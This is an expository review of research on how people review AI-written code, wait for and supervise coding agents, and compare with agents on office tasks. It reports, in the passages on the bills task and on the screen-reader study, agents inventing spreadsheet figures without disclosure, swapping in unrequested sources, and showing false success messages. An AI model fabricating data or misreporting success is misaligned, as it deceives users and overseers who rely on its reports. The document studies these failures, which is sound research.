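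In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues used eye tracking to test whether people review code differently when they think AI wrote it. Thirty-two software practitioners reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by as much as 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex passage of 25 lines. Their average saccade length did not change. Shorter saccades usually go with closer, line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants took more time but were no more thorough, although many said they had been more thorough.

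That conclusion depends on saccade length being a good measure of thoroughness. People who look at a line for longer may also be thinking harder about it. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score who found them, so the study cannot show whether the extra time helped people find the faults.

The way a tool displays code also affects gaze. *From Tokens to Structure* (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 53 people reading short Java programs. When the code appeared gradually, as it does in many chatbots, people made fewer and longer fixations than when it appeared all at once. If fixations are longer in a study of one tool than in a study of another, the display may therefore be the reason. The paper also cites an experiment in which changing the editor's background style changed where novices looked but did not significantly change how well they understood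 the code.

Their participants rested their chins and foreheads on a support, unlike people at work. GAZEAIDE, a research prototype from JetBrains, uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which lines a developer has viewed. Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) describe these records in *GAZEAIDE* as estimates of exposure, "not fixations or understanding". They have not yet evaluated how accurately the tool identifies individual lines during natural reading. The tool does not save the camera video and by default keeps its recordings on the developer's computer. Those recordings may still contain confidential code and conversations, and a history of what the developer looked at and for how long.

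### Reviewing by ear

Eye tracking does not help in studying programmers who are blind. In *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers who use screen readers, which read the contents of the screen aloud. Thirteen were totally blind and three had low vision. In the first part of the study, each had about an hour for a programming task with GitHub Copilot. They used its agent mode more than any other feature.

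The researchers categorized reviewing (going through the assistant's code or replies) separately from validation (running the code or writing tests). Participants spent the most time reviewing, at 11.73 minutes on average, followed by writing prompts and choosing settings, at 7.51 minutes. Reviewing took up about 31% of the 38.29 minutes they spent on programming activities, not counting the assistant's own work.

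In METR's trial, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning AI output. The difference between this figure and the one for the 16 programmers using screen readers can't be used to measure the effect of a screen reader, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Most of the 16 were new to Copilot's more advanced features, they were thinking aloud, and their study had no comparison group of sighted programmers doing the same tasks under the same conditions.

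The interviews show why reviewing code changes by ear can be slow. A sighted programmer can see added and deleted lines in different colours, while a screen reader reads them aloud one after another. One participant had to remember the old code while listening to the new. Another lost track of which changes he had not yet reviewed. A third said reviewing in another tool, Cline, was so awkward that he often accepted its suggestions automatically, then read the files and tested the code.

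Six of the 16 participants asked the assistant to help check its work, for example by asking whether its tests covered everything. This made reviewing easier, but the assistant's account could be wrong. In one session, the chat showed a success message while the terminal, in another part of the window, showed an error. The participant discovered the failure only after the interviewer noticed it. A researcher coding the session from the chat alone would have recorded a successful check.

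A screen recording can capture more evidence of reading from screen reader users than from sighted programmers. Screen reader users move through text with the keyboard, and the researchers asked participants to turn on a keystroke display. The recording can therefore show which passages someone stepped through, but not whether they understood them.

### A randomised test of understanding

All ten developers in the Say, Do, Understand study used AI, so the study cannot show whether AI reduced their understanding. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone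 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). With 52 people, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The paper reports a gap of 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%. However, 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

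The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The time limit may have hidden part of it, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

Screen recordings helped make Shen and Tamkin's experiment possible. In an early pilot without them, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only reduced this to 25%. The researchers then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording so they could check that participants followed the rule. Recordings of later pilots showed people without AI losing time to basic Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio, so the researchers added hints. One participant said being recorded had caused "a little bit of anxiety".

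For the main experiment, the researchers watched 51 recordings and noted the times of ten kinds of event, such as starting to type a question, receiving an answer, pasting code and hitting an error. The list has no event for reading an answer. They measured time spent "interacting" with the assistant, which reached 11 minutes for some people, from the start of typing until the answer appeared. This includes thinking and waiting but not any checking that follows. The paper reports no inter-coder agreement for these annotations.

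From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the people with AI into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to debug or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
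| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin assigned access to AI at random, but participants chose how to use it, so the experiment did not test whether asking for explanations prevents harm to learning. Those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or have known more about related libraries. Those who kept asking for help with debugging may have done so because they were already lost. Shen and Tamkin don't compare prior knowledge across the patterns, and Anthropic says in its summary that this part of the analysis draws no causal link.

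The groups are also very small. The 86% is the average of two people. Their sessions looked almost the same as those of the people who had AI write everything, except that these two asked questions afterwards. The paper also reports that people who used more of their questions for debugging tended to score lower (correlation −0.41, p = 0.043), but it reports only nine debugging questions in total.

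Visible effort may be a poor measure of learning. In one comparison, some participants pasted the assistant's code into their file, and others typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups had similar quiz scores. Here too, participants chose their method rather than being assigned one.

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant, because agents leave people less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared the two with 54 computer science students, who each built a small web game. They randomly assigned students to either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Unlike Shen and Tamkin's participants, the students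 did not know that questions would follow. When the agent group later had to extend the game without the agent, they did not do much better than the chatbot group, despite starting from better code.

Balepur and colleagues also looked at how students who used the agent accepted its edits. The six who at some point accepted edits by simply sending another prompt averaged 62% on the questions, compared with 78% for the seven who accepted changes file by file. But those seven had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand, 71% against 60%. Reviewing each file may have helped them understand the code, or they may have reviewed each file because they could already read it.

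## What people do while the agent runs

People often wait a minute or more for an agent to produce a result they can review. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, call these intervals "micro-waits". Their length is hard to predict. One interviewee said a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour". The researchers tried using a language model to predict the length from the start of a run, but gave up because the predictions were too inaccurate. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the median run stayed about the same length from January to September 2026, but one run in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes.

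### Twelve accounts of waiting

Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. They asked each person about the last two or three times they had waited for an agent, because people describe particular occasions more accurately than their habits.

Ten of the 12 people interviewed said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it search the wrong folder. But most found the agent's account of its steps hard to follow, and one missed the end of runs "all the time" despite watching for it. Eleven also switched to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media. The same person might watch during one wait and do something else during the next, so these are not separate groups of people. The interviews also can't show how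 long anyone spent on each activity.

### With and without a side chat

The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel in the same browser tab as the agent. It follows the run and lists ideas to explore and choices the agent has made that the prompt left open. Users can ask it questions or draft their next prompt in it, but it cannot change the agent's work.

Sixteen people tried Sidecar. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools, each completing one task with Sidecar and one without. They had about 15 minutes per task and thought aloud, but the researchers encouraged them to spend waiting time as they normally would.

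The software logged a wait from when the browser sent a prompt until the agent's reply ended, whether or not the side chat was available. It recorded the length of each wait, whether the agent's tab was in front, which prompts people sent and how they used Sidecar, but not what was on other tabs. If someone left the browser for another application, the log showed "no recorded activity".

| | Without side chat | With side chat |
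|---|---|---|
| Waits logged | 56 | 63 |
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 (46%) | 7 (11%) |
| "My attention drifted away", median out of 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Mental demand, median out of 7 | 2.5 | 5 |

The 35% and 13% understate the time people spent away because they exclude time in other applications. The drop between them is also partly due to the location of the side chat, Sidecar. Without it, two participants opened another agent in a new tab to think of a restaurant name or a logo for their video. The log counted them as away, although they were still working on the task. The same brainstorming in Sidecar would have counted as staying. The log also counted another participant as staying when they picked up a phone and left the agent on the screen to keep an eye on it.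 Software applied these categories, so inter-coder agreement was not an issue, but tab focus was still a poor guide to attention.

Participants reported making more progress during waits with Sidecar, but also doing more mental work. Some of this work was welcome thinking about the task, and some was the effort of relating Sidecar's suggestions to what the agent was doing. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent's work rose from 4.5 to 5, which was not a statistically significant difference. Keeping people on the tab therefore did not clearly improve their supervision of the run.

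The 119 waits came from only 16 people in one session each, and five of them said they had used the tool partly because it was new. The participants also knew a researcher was listening, which may have kept some of them on the task. Even so, without the side chat, people texted, shopped and looked at lunch menus.

### Five explanations for the same wait

Suppose an analyst's agent runs for 90 seconds and she sends it nothing. She may be supervising the run, planning her next prompt, resting, doing other work, or distracted by something she did not mean to open. The evidence for each of these activities depends on the kind of trace.

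| | Full-screen video | Tab focus | Thinking aloud | Interview afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising | Agent's page, perhaps scrolling | On the tab | Comments on the agent's steps | What she was looking for |
| Planning | Agent's page, or notes | Usually on the tab | Ideas for the next prompt | What she decided |
| Resting | Agent's page, no movement | Usually on the tab | Little or nothing | Whether it felt like a break |
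| Other work | Another document or application | Away | Comments on the other task | Why she switched |
| Distraction | Another page, or nothing if she uses a phone | Away, or on the tab if she uses a phone | Perhaps a comment on what she is reading | Whether she meant to leave |

Tab focus can only separate time on the tab from time away. Full-screen video can usually show whether someone has a work document or a shopping site open, but supervising, planning and resting may all look like a motionless page. Asking people to think aloud is the best way to tell supervising from planning, but it is a poor way to study rest because having to keep talking interferes with resting.

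Whether an activity was a distraction depends on what the person intended, so researchers have to ask. One participant spent a wait on messages, email and a calendar, which could all look like work on video, but said such things "add up into stress or noise". Ten of the 16 participants were not quite happy with how they had spent their waits without the side chat.

To protect their privacy, participants shared only the agent's tab on video. The recordings left out their messages, along with evidence that would have helped distinguish other work from distraction.

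The five activities can also overlap. Six participants described having to interrupt a side task to check whether the agent had stopped or needed an answer. With a codebook that allows only one state at a time, a coder would label a minute of email as other work, even if the person looked back at the agent twice.

### Several agents on one desk

Some people start another agent while they wait for the first. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly did this, all from their own research organisation at Microsoft and half of them PhD interns. Waiting was the usual reason for starting another session. The researchers invited the developers to share their screens and demonstrate a real project. Eight estimated that they usually ran three sessions at once, though time-stamped transcripts can measure this more precisely.

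Ten developers arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, though small windows hid detail. Five of them divided the main screen among two to four sessions, two stacked terminal windows and watched for a spinning icon in the tab bar, and three kept a programming editor beside a panel of chats or terminals. The other four developers gave each agent a full screen and switched between them, so they had to deliberately interrupt what they were doing for every check.

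With every layout, developers often missed updates when they looked away. They were most likely to miss errors and requests for clarification, both of which can stall an agent. One developer returned to sessions to find them stuck, and another called such delays "wasting my agent's time". These findings come from interviews and demonstrations, so they do not measure how often agents stalled or for how long.

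The layout also affects whether a screen recording shows which agent the developer is attending to. Each switch shows this when every agent has a full screen, but a recording alone can't show which agent the developer is reading when three are visible at once.

Long and colleagues built a planning tool and dashboard to help with these problems and tested it with 16 other developers, who had 20 minutes for six programming tasks. The developers finished an average of 5.69 tasks with the tool and 4.19 without it. At their busiest, they ran an average of 3.25 agents at once with the tool, up from 2.31. Their ratings of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19 out of 7.

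The developers' sense of control and their success in redirecting agents did not improve significantly. The tasks did not require them to review the code, so the extra output may not have been checked. Two participants said that checking each session by hand had helped them remember what the agents were doing, though in a log that checking would look like wasted time.

### One hour with three agents

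In the sales script episode, the analyst's waiting time depended on whether it included her other work during the runs. With several agents, the two answers can be much further apart. Suppose she runs agents A, B and C for an hour:

| Minutes | What she does | Agents running |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Writes A's first prompt | None |
| 4–8 | Writes B's first prompt | A |
| 8–12 | Writes C's first prompt | A and B |
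| 12–20 | Waits | A, B and C |
| 20–30 | Reviews A's result and writes its next prompt | B until minute 24, and C |
| 30–40 | Reviews B's result and writes its next prompt | A, and C until minute 36 |
| 40–48 | Reviews C's result and writes its next prompt | A and B |
| 48–50 | Waits | A, B and C |
| 50–60 | Reviews A's second result | B and C |

Each agent runs for 36 minutes in total, which makes 108 agent-minutes, or 1.8 agent-hours. The analyst spends 50 minutes prompting and reviewing.

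The one-activity rule counts her as waiting only when she has nothing else to do. The per-agent rule counts a separate wait for each running agent, so one minute can count up to three times.

| | One-activity rule | Per-agent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 1.8 agent-hours | 1.8 agent-hours |
| Her prompting and reviewing | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Her waiting | 10 minutes | 108 minutes |
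| Her total time | 60 minutes | 158 minutes |

The totals differ because she can be blocked on one agent's task while she is busy with another's. Between minutes 20 and 24, she reviews A's work while B and C are still running. The one-activity rule counts those four minutes only as reviewing, while the per-agent rule also counts eight minutes of waiting, four for each unfinished agent.

The one-activity rule is right for a time budget or for calculating what her time costs. If the agents had answered instantly, she would have saved ten minutes, not 108. METR's 4% figure for waiting also follows this rule. The per-agent rule measures how long running agents held up the tasks, which helps predict when the tasks will be finished. Adding its totals together as if they were her working time would count one hour as more than two and a half.

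Surveys of daily life face the same problem with childcare. The UN Statistics Division's *Guide to Producing Statistics on Time Use* distinguishes a person's primary activity from anything else they do at the same time. When a parent cooks while a child sleeps nearby, cooking is the primary activity, and the parent is also "on call" for the child. Similarly, in the last ten minutes the analyst is reviewing A's result while on call for B and C. Recording the two separately keeps the total for her primary activities at 60 minutes, while a second column shows that at least one agent was running for 56 of them. The guide also reports that people generally recall on-call care only when an interviewer asks about it. People who report their own time with agents may likewise leave out background supervision unless they are asked about it.

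### When the agents wait for the person

Agents also wait for people. In the example, B finishes at minute 24 but the analyst does not turn to it until minute 30, and C waits from minute 36 to 40. We can't tell from the start and stop times whether she knew they were ready but was busy, or had not noticed.

Research on controlling several drones treats these two delays separately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula for the number of machines one person can handle, known as fan-out:

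fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Here *NT* (neglect time) is how long a machine can be left alone and *IT* (interaction time) is how long the person then needs to deal with it. If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs ten minutes of review and prompting, one person can handle three. Cummings and Mitchell add the time a machine spends waiting for attention, *WT*, to the interaction time:

fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

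If each agent waits five minutes, the figure falls to 20/15 + 1, or about 2.3. In their simulation, with operators supervising four drones, adding the waits lowered the predicted number by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice when a drone needed them. This fits the missed updates that developers described to Long and colleagues, although the consequences are usually less serious for a coding agent, which loses time, than for a drone, which may be lost altogether.

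*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that ask a person a question and keep working while the person deals with it. A log of starts and stops would show such an agent as running, even while its question was unanswered.

### Lost output or needed rest

The analyst's ten minutes with nothing else to do can be seen as lost output. In *The downside of downtime*, Brodsky and Amabile (2018) estimate that US employers pay roughly $100 billion a year in wages for time when employees are involuntarily idle. In their survey, 78.1% of employees had such idle time, and 21.7% had it every day (University of Texas at Austin, *The downside to downtime at work*, 2017).

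Brodsky and Amabile also found in experiments that people slow down towards the end of a task when they expect to be idle after it. The experiments did not involve agents, but if the same happens when people use them, an analyst who knows she will have to wait may take longer over her prompt. A time budget would count that extra time as prompting, so the minutes labelled as waiting would understate the time lost to the wait. However, a wait of 70 seconds may be too short to have this effect.

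The other view is that some of this time is useful as rest or reflection and should be left alone. Pu and colleagues cite research in which people spent roughly 60% of naturally occurring waiting time on leisure, and other work suggesting that short breaks help sustain attention. One of their interviewees said that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system".

Filling every pause with more work can be tiring. Ranganathan and Ye (2026) report in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, that some workers got into the habit of prompting AI during breaks and later realised that the breaks no longer felt restful. In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business, the researchers describe people sending prompts at lunch and before meetings. A developer in the *ParallelPilot* interviews said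 that running several sessions on different features left the brain "fried quickly".

A company that counted only idle minutes would see these changes as improvements. It would also count an analyst as idle while she thought about her next prompt. France's privacy regulator has objected to employers treating computer inactivity as time not worked.

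## Human and agent recordings of the same office tasks

Most of the recordings discussed so far show people and agents working together, so they reveal little about how either would do the same job alone. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents working separately on the same 16 office tasks, used a language model to turn each recording into a list of named steps, and compared the lists.

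### Sixteen tasks and 112 recordings

Wang and colleagues started from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and picked five skills that many computer jobs share: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They left out communication and decision-making. The 16 tasks included making slides about stock data, matching invoices and designing a company's landing page. Most came from TheAgentCompany, an existing test of agents in a simulated software firm, in which a program scores the work at several checkpoints. The researchers estimate that the five skills cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in 287 occupations, but 16 tasks are a small sample of that work.

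Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task, using any software they liked, including AI if they chose. This produced 48 human recordings. Four agents attempted every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, OpenHands with GPT-4o, and OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.

The recording tool saved each click, scroll and key press with a screenshot. The average human recording had 5,831 actions, or 981 after the researchers merged single key presses into phrases and cleaned up the scrolling. The average agent recording had 34, partly because an agent can write an entire file in one action. ChatGPT Agent and Manus did not provide their full logs, so the researchers inferred these agents' actions from the thoughts and screenshots they displayed, and could time the actions only to the minute.

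A tool like this also captures whatever else a freelancer types or opens. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 38 of the human recordings, which are public, and found personal activities unrelated to the task. They advise anyone using such data to consider redacting screenshots and keystrokes first.

### From clicks to named steps

The toolkit built each workflow in three stages:

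1. It compared each screenshot with the next, pixel by pixel, and cut the recording where the average squared difference was large, as when someone switches from a browser to a code editor.
2. This produced too many pieces, since zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looked at neighbouring pieces and merged those that belonged together.
3. The same model named the goal of each piece, then grouped the pieces under broader goals until it reached the whole task. "Create and edit stock analysis presentations", for example, contains "create the slide deck", which contains individual clicks.

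The second stage matters most for studying how people check their work. The paper describes this stage as merging pieces that share a goal, such as widening columns and adding borders in Excel. But in the prompt in its appendix, the only test is whether two screens show the same software. Under that rule, entering figures in Excel and then checking them there counts as one step, while glancing at the instructions in a browser starts a new one.

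The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check whether the actions in each step fitted the step's name and whether each step was distinct. It classified the actions as fitting the name in 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agent steps, and classified 83.8% of human steps and 98.1% of agent steps as distinct. Its agreement with human judgements, measured by kappa, was 0.637 for the names and 0.781 for distinctness.

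Those kappas show that people and the model mostly agreed on whether a finished step was acceptable, but they do not measure whether a person would have cut the recording in the same places or chosen the same names. The test was also lenient, because the prompt told the model to accept any actions that attempted to make progress towards the goal.

### How far the workflows matched

To compare two workflows, the researchers had a language model pair the steps, then corrected the pairs by hand. The matching score is the share of steps across both workflows that were paired. If a person took six steps and an agent took four, and five of the person's steps and three of the agent's were paired, the score is 8/10, or 80%.

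The main text reports that people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps. The appendix gives 74.6% for all pairs, and 84.4% for pairs in which the agent reached the end of the task and the person worked without AI. The 83.0% is the unweighted average of the five matching scores below. Those scores average 84.7% when weighted by the number of tasks, so they probably cover only the better-matched pairs. Pairs of people shared 83.5% of their steps, and pairs of agents shared 70.2%.

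| Skill | Tasks | Steps matched | People's quality score | Agents' quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 4 | 84.5% | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Engineering | 4 | 90.0% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation and administration | 4 | 88.0% | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Writing | 2 | 80.3% | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 2 | 72.1% | 91.7% | 60.6% |

Matched steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time. This is not very surprising, since everyone had the same written instructions and some steps, such as analysing data and then presenting them, have a fixed order. Engineering had the highest matching score but the agents' lowest quality score. Even if the two columns cover different runs, a high matching score is not evidence that an agent did the steps well.

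Agents and people also matched much less on the smaller steps within the broad steps they shared. Agents matched 34.9% of these smaller steps when the person had used a program, and 7.1% when the person had not. Agents wrote code in 93.8% of cases, even for visual work. To analyse stock data and present it, people used Excel or a Jupyter notebook and then PowerPoint or Gamma, an AI slide tool, while agents mostly used Python and typed commands. For the landing page, one agent drew a picture with a Python image library and another wrote HTML.

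In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 16 people with an agent on 30 desktop tasks and also found that similarity depended on the level of behavior measured. On a scale of 0 to 100, the agent's patterns of clicks and keystrokes scored 42.8 for similarity to those of sighted users, who scored 86.2 with one another. For methods, such as opening or editing a file, the agent scored 73.5 and sighted users scored 76.8. A figure for how similarly people and agents work is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which level it measures.

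### Quality, speed and invented data

Across all tasks, people scored 84.6% on the checkpoints and agents scored 47.3%. The best agent, Manus, scored 53.0%. People also did things that the checkpoints may not have rewarded. Two of the three people who designed the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, which none of the agents did.

On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These costs include failed attempts but not the time someone would need to check the work.

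In some cases that checking would have been essential. One agent could not read figures from pictures of bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports it had been given, so it used reports it found on the web instead. Wang and colleagues do not report how common such cases were, but they do report calculation errors in 37.5% of the agents' data analysis work.

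### AI for one step, or for the whole task

Nobody told the freelancers to avoid AI, and about a quarter of their recordings show at least one AI tool. In three quarters of those, the person used AI for a single step, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas. In the rest, the person relied on AI for the whole task.

| How the person used AI | Match with people working without AI | Time compared with them |
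|---|---|---|
| For a single step | 76.8% | 24.3% faster |
| For the whole task | 40.3% | 17.7% slower |

The workflows of people who worked without AI matched one another at 84.0%, so using AI for one step changed the workflow only a little. People who handed the whole task to AI shifted from making things to reviewing and debugging what the AI had made.

The slowdown is weak evidence, however, because only about 12 of the 48 recordings involved AI. About nine people used it for a step and three used it for everything. They also decided for themselves how much to use it. Wang and colleagues suggest that people with less expertise may have been more likely to hand over the whole task. If so, they might have been slower even without AI.

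The human recordings also show checking unrelated to AI. Skilled workers often checked intermediate results, especially those they had produced with a program. Someone who edits a chart by hand sees each change as it happens, so they have less to check later. People also went back to the instructions during long tasks, which agents did not.

### The bills, side by side

The task with the invented figures asked for data from pictures of bills from a company outing. Wang and colleagues later gave the agent a person's workflow to follow, which makes three versions of the same job:

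| | Person | Agent, first run | Agent with a person's workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the bills | Looks at each picture | Tries to extract the figures and fails | Views the bills one by one |
| Recording the figures | Types them into Excel | Makes up plausible figures | Extracts them from each bill in turn |
| Finishing | Completes the spreadsheet | Delivers a spreadsheet and does not mention the invention | Delivers a correct spreadsheet |

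One freelancer also tried to automate the reading with text-recognition software, got poor results and gave up on it.

Based on comparisons like this, Wang and colleagues propose dividing work by how easily a program can do it. Agents would take steps with a reliable programmed solution, such as cleaning a large spreadsheet. People would take steps that depend on looking, so for the outing bills, a person would read the figures and an agent would add them up. Steps like designing a logo fall in between, because a program can do them only in a roundabout way. For these, the researchers are unsure whether agents should get better at programming or learn to work as people do.

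The third column complicates that division, because the same agent could read the bills once it had a procedure. In a data analysis task, however, Manus got stuck finding the files, and a person's workflow did not help. When a person collected the files first, Manus finished the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The best place to divide a task therefore depends on why the agent failed, which the list of steps does not always show.

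In the first run on the bills, the toolkit named one step "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed". The instructions called for this step, but the agent had invented the five entries. Someone who read only the list of named steps would have wrongly concluded that the agent had done the job.

### What a model saves and where it errs

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues needed about 25 minutes to label a short recording by hand, or 12 hours for 30 recordings with 2,342 actions. At that rate, labelling the 48 freelancers' recordings would take roughly 240 hours. A model can relabel every recording when the researchers change the codebook, which few projects would have time to do by hand.

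Models recognise what is on the screen better than what the person is doing with it. Peng and Feng (2026), in *Single-agent vs. Multi-agents for Automated Video Analysis*, tested three models from 2025 on 507 clips of students' screens, each 20 seconds long. They scored the models with F1, which falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses correct ones. The models scored 0.88 to 0.98 for the kind of software in use, but 0.68 to 0.79 for actions such as scrolling or copying text. The models also sometimes described details that were not in the video. Two human coders had agreed with a kappa of 0.945 on the same clips.

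Adding a log of clicks and keystrokes to screenshots brought a model's descriptions closer to those written by people. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026), the log raised the similarity score from 0.60 to 0.70, measured against 354 human-written descriptions. With screenshots alone, the model tended to miss brief keyboard actions, such as a single typed command.

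When a model labels the steps in a recording, it disagrees with people more often about where a step begins or ends than about what to call it. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a fixed list of 14 methods instead of letting it invent names, and its choices agreed with a person's for 79.5% of actions in the average recording. They inspected 136 of the disagreements about methods. In 93.4%, the model had put a boundary in a different place or had merged or split steps. In the other 6.6%, it had given the same stretch a different name. As with human coders, such errors distort counts of how often checking follows editing more than they distort total times.

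The models are also least accurate when people are correcting errors or searching for something. Jiang and colleagues developed a newer method that accurately described 79.9% of steps in straightforward stretches of work, but only 66.7% in these stretches. They found error correction in 89% of the recordings. Researchers who want to count correction loops therefore have to rely on the labels most likely to be wrong.

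These percentages come from a model judge, and the choice of judge can affect them more than the choice of method. Jiang and colleagues also ran the original toolkit with GPT-5.4 on the 38 recordings. GPT-5.5 rated 30.3% of the toolkit's step descriptions accurate, while Claude Sonnet 5 rated 68.6% accurate. Both figures are far below the 92.8% in the first study, which used a more lenient question and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade its own labels.

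A model's agreement with people doesn't show that its labels are reliable if the people disagree with one another. *SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority of five raters accepted 88.3% of a model's labels for video, including coding sessions, but the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40 (alpha). In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), strong models agreed with the original annotators of one dataset at about 0.44, almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another (0.45). Both figures are well below the usual threshold of 0.667.

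A model can code the same material consistently and still disagree with human coders, so its codes need to be compared with theirs. In *What Does the Model See?* (2026), a study of news videos, six models gave identical codes at least 97% of the time when the researchers repeated the analysis. But on whether news was negative, agreement between the best automated method and human coders reached an alpha of 0.60, compared with 0.91 among the human coders.

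A convincing check would apply the rules for double-coding to the model. At least two people would divide a sample into segments and label them without seeing the model's version. The results should include separate scores for segment boundaries and labels, along with how well the people agreed with each other. If a model is used to score the comparison, it should come from a different developer than the model that wrote the labels, and people should check its scoring too.

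Broader labels may help protect privacy. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of 18 people and agents had produced a recording. It was right 43.3% of the time from descriptions of individual actions and 13.0% of the time from the named methods, compared with 5.6% by chance. The researchers warn that using the named methods doesn't guarantee anonymity.

### Why an agent's log is easier to divide

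An agent's own log avoids much of this difficulty. *Agent ATO*, by Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026), presents a tool that draws timelines from the logs of Pi, a coding agent. Pi marks the start and end of each turn, meaning one reply from the language model and any resulting commands. The tool treats each turn as a segment, so nobody has to infer boundaries from changing pixels. Simple rules then give each segment one or more of four tags. A command that lists files counts as discovery, one that displays a file as reading, one that edits a file as writing, and one that runs a test as execution.

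Kawamoto and colleagues ran the agent Pi ten times on each of two real software bugs. The timeline of one run showed tests after each round of edits. In another run on the same bug, the agent took a similar approach but edited several times without ever running a test. A researcher coding a screen recording of a person would have had to watch the video to find this out.

The timeline shows the order of turns but not how long they took, although the log contains the times. Kawamoto and colleagues have not yet checked the tags against human coders. The tags describe the kind of command, not its purpose or result. A script that writes invented figures to a file would get the same tag as one that writes real figures, though a suspicious reader could read the script in the log.

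Jiang and colleagues used the same difference. Their method needs a model to interpret and group the raw events in a human recording, but it skips that stage for coding agents, whose commands already have a clear meaning. This makes comparisons between people and agents uneven. In the first study, people's steps scored lower for distinctness, perhaps because people work in a less orderly way, or only because the toolkit was worse at dividing their recordings.

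### Which steps to hand over

The agents in Wang and colleagues' study are now well out of date. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) trace the change in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, using results from OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. In the original evaluation, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. By July 2026, leading agents exceeded 85% on a revised version. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of tasks, and agents still lost track of instructions and skipped checks. It is therefore no longer safe to divide work on the assumption that agents struggle to find a file or read a bill, although long tasks remained hard for them.

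As agents improve, it is tempting to conclude that people should hand over every step an agent can do alone. But the time saved also depends on the person's own work. Suppose a step takes *h* minutes by hand, prompting takes *p* and checking takes *c*, and the person finds an error and redoes the step with probability *q*. Handing it over saves the person time only if

*p* + *c* + *qh* < *h*

If an agent gets a 20-minute step wrong half the time, prompting and checking together must take less than ten minutes for the agent to save time. Checking all the bills means reading every one again, so *c* is nearly as large as *h*. Even an agent that never made a mistake would save little time unless the person trusted it enough to check only a few bills.

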